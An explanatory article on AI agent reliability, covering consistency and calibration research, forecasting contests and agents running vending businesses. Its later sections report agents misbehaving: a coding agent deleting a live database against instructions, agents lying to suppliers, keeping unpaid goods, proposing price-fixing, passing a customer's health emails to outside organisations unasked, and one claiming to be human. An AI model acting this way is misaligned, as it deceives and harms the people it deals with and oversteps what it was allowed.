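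Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lags behind accuracy. The final version of their study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and uses two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web and reading files. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other people had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

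They split reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out alike. Each agent did each task five times, with the randomness in its choice of words turned off where the provider allowed it.
- Robustness, or whether the agent copes with small changes. The researchers reworded each task five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed things like field names and date formats.
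- Predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence tells users when it will fail.
- Safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

For one task, the consistency of the outcome is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a model with 12.9% accuracy has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as one with 73.3%. The score means little unless one reads it beside the accuracy.

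The first version of the study scored every task with mixed results as zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as a coin toss. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula overstated the spread between runs by a factor of 5/4. The new formula errs slightly the other way. Over five runs, an agent whose results were as random as coin tosses would average 0.2 instead of zero, because chance alone often produces four or five matching results.

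The main conclusion did not change after the correction. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The update added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA.

GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of GAIA runs right, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and its outcome consistency was 0.60. If it had been equally likely to get every question right, its consistency would have been about 0.25. So GAIA too is a mixture of questions that the model gets right or wrong every time and questions on which its results vary. It did better on the airline tasks, with 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.83.

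The other results were less predictable. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded a request, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". This happened more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a request can lead an agent to run a different web search, while the airline tasks can be completed in only a few valid ways. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a problem.

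Two benchmarks, with one harness each, are thin evidence for a law about AI progress. The GAIA runs were also flawed because agents could find the answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites, and some went straight to them. Princeton fixed this problem for the final version.

### How bad the errors are

Two agents with the same success rate can do very different amounts of damage. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run, look for broken rules, and rate the worst breach in each task as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The safety score is

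1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of those breaches)

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports breaches in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, for a safety score of 0.96. An agent that did serious harm in 4% of tasks would get the same score as one that committed minor breaches in 15%. Because averages hide disasters, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability figure and treat any decline in it as a separate warning.

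The most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious breaches were rare, though it is hard to tell how rare from 26 tasks. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues mention the coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. They think that tests of severity could have exposed the weakness beforehand, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will almost never turn up in a few hundred.

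### Newer models

Princeton's update had not yet covered Claude Opus 4.8, and its list stops before GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable and Gemini 4, so its figures don't show whether the slow trend has continued. Other benchmarks have tested some of these models, but on different tasks.

In May, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts at a task rather than at least one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), published in November, gave agents engineering tasks in codebases they had not seen and ran each task five times. GPT-6 Astra got full marks at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 and every time on 9. Which model is better depends on whether the user can spot a failed attempt and try again.

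That benchmark also shows how an overall score can mislead. Claude Fable 5.1's total score changed the least from round to round, yet its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. Gains on some tasks offset losses on others, which wouldn't help a customer with only one task.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from October, when a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. A single run would not have shown which tasks the model could pass reliably. So even the newest models often fail at tasks they have shown they can do, though the difference between Astra and Kimi-K3 suggests that some are becoming much more consistent.

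### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

On long jobs, an agent usually works with a record of what it has already done, which creates a further problem. To isolate this problem, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

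Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested was less than 50% likely to still be correct by turn 15. Contrary to the assumption of a fixed error rate, the models also made more errors per turn as they went on, whereas people usually get better at a chore with practice.

The researchers saw two possible causes. A longer record might be harder to work with, or the models might be influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, they rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a flawless record, very large models were almost perfect, so length alone wasn't the problem for them. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and using a bigger model didn't prevent it. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.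 They explain it as a result of training on text, which they say teaches a model to continue in the manner of what came before, so it tends to follow many wrong sums with another.

Reasoning largely removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Working out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers may also have helped. For models without reasoning, deleting the old turns helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove the effect.

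Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly managed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540. These are 2025 models, and the best models of late 2026 are probably better.

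An agent with a calculator wouldn't do this task by hand, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting mistakes. But the researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA and a simulated web shop. Their remedy, deleting the record, seems to conflict with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. However, keeping a running total requires only the last correct sum, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player that forgets the rules has to discover them again. A good harness would keep what the agent has learned and delete its failed attempts.

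### Steady errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of mistake remains as models improve. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in what the model does on average, and variance is the scatter around that average. For example, an agent that always leaves the delivery charge out of a refund has a bias, while one that refunds a different amount each time for the same order has variance.

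If a model passes a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. If the model always fails, all of the error is bias. If it fails one time in ten, the error is 0.10, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", and measured it on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and AI safety questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question.

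The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be simply because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate but varied considerably more, which made their mistakes harder to predict.

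Bigger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors on easy questions were more systematic, but on the hardest questions variance made up the same or a larger share of the error, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

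The Qwen3 models had at most 32 billion parameters, however, and the results for GPT-6 Astra on business tasks point the other way. Astra failed in 41.7% of its attempts. If p is its success rate on a task, its variance is the average of p − p² over the tasks, which can't be more than the average of p − p²⁰. Its pass^20 was 46.9%, so the variance was at most 58.3 − 46.9, or 11.4 percentage points. Bias therefore made up at least 72% of Astra's error. Astra failed at much the same tasks each time, which is easier to discover in a trial but harder to fix by running the agent again.

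### What retries, votes and checks can repair

Trying again works if a checker can recognise a good result and a failed attempt does no harm. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded in only 52% of its attempts at the business tasks, but it solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. With a perfect checker and a way to undo every failure, it would have beaten a single attempt by any of the leading models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can sample several attempts and verify them, and GPT-6 Astra to users who need the first attempt to be right.

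Retrying doesn't help with a task that the agent never gets right. On METR's mixture of thirds, no number of attempts would raise success above 67%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, labels its tasks "go", "divert" or "stop" according to how the agent should proceed. For 11 of the 13 agents, there was no "divert" task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent did so on 11% of the "divert" tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* concludes that these failures persist when agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly.

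An imperfect checker makes this worse. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, 97.5% of the accepted results are correct. But on a task where the agent is right 5% of the time, only 34% of them are. If a harness keeps retrying that task until the checker accepts a result, it will eventually get one accepted, but that result will be wrong about two times out of three.

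Checking each step helps most in a long job. Suppose each step fails 1% of the time. If a checker catches nine in ten of those failures before the next step and the agent fixes them, the error rate per step drops to 0.1%, and the length at which half of jobs succeed rises from 69 steps to 693. This works only if the checker doesn't share the agent's blind spots. A program that compares a refund with the price on the order doesn't share them, but a second language model might. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models make increasingly similar errors as they get larger.

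Majority voting does not require a checker. If an agent chooses between two options and is right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right 97.2% of the time, and the chance of eight correct decisions in a row rises from 43% to 80%. If the agent is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 35%. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged E of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original size but the bias did not change. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the length of the addition task that models could complete.

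In real work, retries and votes have to come before the first irreversible step, because after that the agent has only one attempt. A harness can run an agent's reasoning five times and compare the proposed actions before it sends a payment, but it can't do the same with the payment itself. Much of an office job allows retries, since reading a database or drafting a reply is easy to repeat, but a negotiation with a supplier can't be rerun because the supplier remembers the first offer.

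A cautious owner could also run the agent three times on each case and have the harness call a clerk whenever the results differ. This would catch a large part of the random errors for three times the computation, but it would miss errors that all three runs share. If the agent overlooks the scorched socket every time it reads the kettle complaint, each run will end with a £40 refund and a closed case, so the harness won't call a clerk.

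## Do they know when they are likely to be wrong?

An agent that could tell which of its decisions were likely to be wrong would need less checking. It could also hand those cases to a person and decide the rest soundly. Suppose an agent would get 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong. If it passes 150 cases to a clerk, including 90 of those 100, it makes ten mistakes in the 850 it decides alone. Its error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%, although it is no better at deciding refunds. If it picked the 150 at random, its error rate would stay at about 10%.

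### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it will get right than to those it will get wrong. An agent can be perfect at either one and still fail at the other.

Suppose an AI agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and states 70% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer who only has time to check 30 tasks choose which ones to check. A second agent also solves 70 of 100 tasks, but states 90% confidence on those and 80% on the 30 it fails. It is badly calibrated, since it is never right when it states 80%, but the reviewer can find every failure by checking the tasks marked 80%.

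The Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, also works for an agent's forecasts of its own success. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. To calculate it, pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Here is a small case:

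| Task | Stated confidence | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Success | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | Failure | 0.49 |
| D | 60% | Success | 0.16 |
| E | 30% | Failure | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.79, so the Brier score is 0.79/5, or about 0.16. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

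The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so two agents can score about the same even when they differ in the way that matters to the clerk. The shop's agent scores 0.21 and the insurer's agent 0.20, although their AUROCs are 0.5 and 1. Poor calibration is also easier to correct without changing the agent. The insurer can learn from past cases that its agent fails when it gives 80%, but the shop can't pick out likely failures this way because its agent always gives the same number.

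### Better calibrated, but no better at spotting failures

In the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Many older models were badly calibrated, but recent ones, especially the Claude models, were much better. Discrimination, which is how well confidence ratings separate an agent's successes from its failures, generally improved on the airline tasks but mostly got worse on GAIA. After adding newer models, the researchers still describe discrimination as stagnating.

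In Princeton's overall table, calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but AUROCs range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate of the 15 agents, which was right 80% of the time, had an AUROC of 0.54, the joint lowest. A firm that chose it for its accuracy would get almost no help from the agent's stated confidence in deciding which answers to check. The agent scored 0.81 on the study's overall measure of predictability, which is one minus the Brier score, but would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence every time.

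Errors in the benchmark caused some of the apparent overconfidence. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and calibration improved when the researchers excluded the airline tasks with known mistakes. They suspect that discrimination has lagged because developers have not yet tried to improve it.

### Predicting success before starting

A warning is most useful before the agent has spent money or done something irreversible. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could give such warnings by offering them contracts to write short programs. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and a model could decline. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and saw the result of each one it accepted. The researchers picked contracts that the model had a 50% chance of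 completing, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, the same as declining all of them. A model that could predict its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. Their choices were roughly rational given those estimates, so the estimates were the main problem. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it use its existing ability to tell which contracts it could do, though that ability had not improved.

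These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched off reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before estimating its chances. They did not test people on the same tasks, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own answers to trivia questions about as well as people did, or better.

AI models were still overconfident in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, before starting, their chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but not by enough, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. A firm that uses a small model to save money may therefore get more failures and less accurate estimates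 of how likely they are.

### Doubt in the middle of a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt, so the estimates can be checked for improvement as the work goes on.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after seeing the result |
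|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell during the work and recovered once there was a finished program to look at. The drops were almost useless as a warning, because they were about as large in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed. A harness that called an engineer whenever the estimate dropped sharply would have interrupted good work as often as bad.

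Simply seeing a finished program seems to have made the models more confident. In one task, a model that had read the request and the existing code, but no attempted solution, gave a 45% chance of success, citing the risk that the agent wouldn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed. For all three models, AUROCs were slightly higher before the attempt (0.53 to 0.64) than after it (0.51 to 0.58), though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

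Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs brought its estimates closer to the truth. For GPT, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which a simple statistical correction would have done better. For Claude and Gemini, it may also have made the estimates better at separating successes from failures, but again the sample was too small to be sure. Asking models from different companies doesn't easily solve the problem either. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

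Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked models to estimate their chances of success after every action on a different set of programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on the ones they failed. The results may differ because these agents were rating their own work on easier tasks. Reasoning models were no better than the others at estimating their chances.

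An average AUROC can also overstate how well an agent recognizes its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured separately how well agents could tell which tasks were hard and which attempts at the same task were going wrong. For two agents doing simulated household chores, the AUROC was 0.88 and 0.74 between tasks, but only 0.65 for both between attempts at one task. Counting the steps taken so far distinguished between those attempts better, at 0.75 and 0.68, presumably because failed attempts take longer. An owner can learn which jobs are hard from a trial, so the agent's confidence is most useful when it shows that a particular attempt has gone wrong, and these agents were poor at that. Both were small, untrained for this purpose and based on an old model, so stronger agents may do better.

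### Asking for help

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out mathematically when an agent should pass a task to a stronger model, given a running estimate of its own chance of success. The benefit depends on how well calibrated that estimate is. An agent that is 73% confident in work that succeeds 35% of the time will keep tasks it should hand over.

Agents also need help when their instructions are incomplete, however skilled they are. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each of 300 database and programming tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts. The table shows the results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each.

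| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The GPT models rarely asked for missing information and guessed instead. Gemini found more of what was missing but asked many vague questions. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks or asked about more than 37% of the facts missing from them.

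The share of tasks solved understates how good the agents were at asking, because a task counted as solved only if the agent resolved every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 14% of the time. The benchmark therefore also has a score that combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that asks about everything does badly on this score. If it needed 50 questions to find four of five gaps, it would score 14.5%.

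Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could read the task and ask questions but couldn't look at the database, compared with 61% when it could. An owner who invites questions only at the start would miss most of what the agent needs to ask.

Developers seem able to train this skill. Most benchmarks score a lucky guess the same as a careful question, so models have had little incentive to learn to ask. When the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for good questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks. Training on one type of task also helped with the other.

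Later models have improved a lot. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are higher than any model scored in April, on either of the benchmark's measures, when it had to decide whether to ask. Some of the gain may come from better harnesses. Trinh, Luu and colleagues note in a follow-up that the April tests used an older harness and that complete ones such as Claude Code and Codex have since appeared.

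### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask, and the sound decision is to give up. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), on iXBT, describes an experiment from October in which six agents tried to recover £350 for a cancelled train journey from London to Glasgow. The customer had missed the 28-day deadline by a week. She told the agent to do everything it could and said she couldn't answer questions. The researchers intercepted all the emails, and another model wrote the replies.

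None of the agents got the money back. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Muse Spark 1.3 kept writing for all 12 weeks of the experiment and sent 54 of its 69 messages to the bank. Claude Fable 5.1 found emails about illness in the customer's inbox and passed the details to five organisations to excuse her late claim, though she had never suggested that excuse. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most restrained, sending eight messages and making no legal threats.

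Each agent had only one run, so the experiment can't rank the models. The harness also prompted the agents to continue whenever they finished, and the customer had asked for persistence. But a person with the same instructions would probably have noticed after a few refusals that more emails were unlikely to help and that some might do harm.

### Forecasting contests

Models estimate their own chances of success poorly, but the best AI systems are now very good at handling uncertainty as measured by forecasting contests. These contests are a good test because entrants give probabilities for real events and lose points for being too sure.

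On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether a virus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. One man in Texas built the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months.

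Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters, whom it selects for their records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The last column below converts the average scores into probabilities.

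| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability if the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

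In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion. It argues that an AI tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, and says that Good Judgment's own forecasters barely reacted to some news about American interest rates and turned out to be right. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that it has made few comparisons with AI.

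AI systems can predict the world about as well as professionals and still misjudge their own work. This is probably partly because the two skills were measured in different systems, under different conditions. The best forecasting bots are specialised systems, and their developers can replay old questions as often as they like to see which changes would have improved the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes much of the bots' success to speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. The agents in the self-prediction experiments were mostly asked just once for a number. A developer could treat "will this refund be correct?" as a forecasting question too and give the system a record of similar refunds to work from, which should at least improve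 calibration.

### Questions that somebody else chose

Forecasting contests supply the questions, so they don't test whether a forecaster would notice that a question needs asking. If somebody asked a good bot how likely a scorched socket is to start a fire, it would probably give a sensible answer, but the agent handling the kettle complaint has to think of the question first.

A contest forecaster also doesn't have to act on the answer. Betting is closer to making a decision, because the bettor has to choose which forecasts to risk money on. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecasts differ from the market's, and that its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. That is encouraging, but one summer's gain could easily be luck. Small bets also rarely change the events they are about, unlike a decision such as raising a shop's prices, which affects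 the shop's sales.

To choose between actions, an agent needs to forecast what would happen under each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AIs were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

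Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Shops that recall a kettle probably have more fires among their customers than shops that don't, because fires lead shops to recall kettles. An agent that mistook this correlation for the effect of a recall might leave a dangerous kettle on sale.

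## How well do they run a business or a project on their own?

A shop owner has to work out which questions need answering, as well as answer them. She decides what to sell, notices when sales have slipped, and may never learn whether a particular decision was right. Profit is a rough measure of her decisions, but it comes late and depends partly on luck. Researchers test AI agents in simulated businesses, where they can rerun the same year many times, and in real ones, which can't be rerun but have real customers.

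### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI agents businesses to run and studies what they do. *Vending-Bench*, a paper by its founders (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives each agent a vending machine and $500, and charges it $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers online and orders by email. It then tells a second agent, playing a human worker, to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A formula sets how much customers buy based on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Each of the agent's tasks is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them for months.

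Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end of five runs. A person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

That run went wrong in the same way as most failed runs. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the worker to stock the machine and got an error, because the goods were due later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agent tried to contact a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and then reported the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In a similarly confused run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to issue a refund.

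A full memory doesn't seem to have caused these breakdowns. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but the day that space filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory. The breakdowns look more like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a record full of mistakes leads to more mistakes, though nobody tested that explanation here.

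Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The table combines its leaderboard with the scores in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from late September.

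| Model | Average balance after a year, from $500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

The leading models now work at a steady rate all year and show no sign of breaking down. They also get good prices by haggling or finding cheaper suppliers. A newer model doesn't always run a shop better, since Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5.

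Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That is four times Astra's balance, although the figure is a calculation and not the result of a person playing the game. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, close to a straight line, and would reach $63,000 in mid-2031 if that continued. METR's time horizons have doubled every few months over the same period, so progress on software tasks may be a poor guide to progress in running a business. However, there is a limit to what one vending machine can earn, so its profits could never have kept doubling for long.

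Some of the money also came from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 quoted invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The simulation counts this money in full, but a real shop that treated its suppliers this way would risk losing them or ending up in court.

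### Twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The machines stand in factories, campuses, housing blocks, shopping areas and offices, where customers' tastes differ. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan, and unsold food expires. The researchers based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices.

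The agents' rival was an ordinary program built around an old rule for goods that spoil. The rule sets the stock of each product so that the chance of meeting all the demand equals

m / (m + w)

where m is the profit lost when one more customer finds the shelf empty, and w is the loss from one unit left unsold. If a sandwich earns 6 yuan when it sells and loses 2 when it doesn't, the ratio is 6/8, so the program keeps enough sandwiches to meet demand three times out of four. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks every week and tries out small price changes.

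| Operator | Net assets after 180 days, in yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| The rule-based program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. It did so in all three of its runs and grew its money 58% more than the program did. Its computing cost roughly $240 a run, compared with about $3 for DeepSeek, but the extra profit was well over $10,000. None of the other four models' 12 runs beat the program. These models fared much like Dawes's admissions committee, which had more information than the equal-weights formula but predicted worse. Several of them are cheaper than their makers' best models, so the result doesn't show that most leading models would lose to the program.

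The agents had six months to learn what sold, but 13 of the 15 runs grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues warn that changes in stock and conditions such as the weather could explain some of the slowdown.

### Claude's shops

Andon Labs soon moved on to real customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents made all the business decisions, and people restocked the machines for a fee.

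The most famous trial was Project Vend, run jointly with Anthropic. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a kiosk in Anthropic's San Francisco office. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) describes how it chose the stock, set the prices and took requests through the office chat system. Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into giving steep discounts and selling tungsten cubes below cost. For a while, it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

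Anthropic then tried newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and changed how the shop worked. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that checklists and better tools helped a great deal. Claudius now had to look up what an item cost before quoting a price, and it got a proper stock system and customer records. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but Claudius's promises became realistic and the shop became more profitable.

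Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items. But refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also exchanged messages through the night about eternal transcendence. Seymour shared too many of Claudius's weaknesses to be a good check on it.

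In December 2025, Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar kiosk, run by an agent that had a boss. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent had $1,000 to spend and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. Even with a boss, the business was soon ruined.

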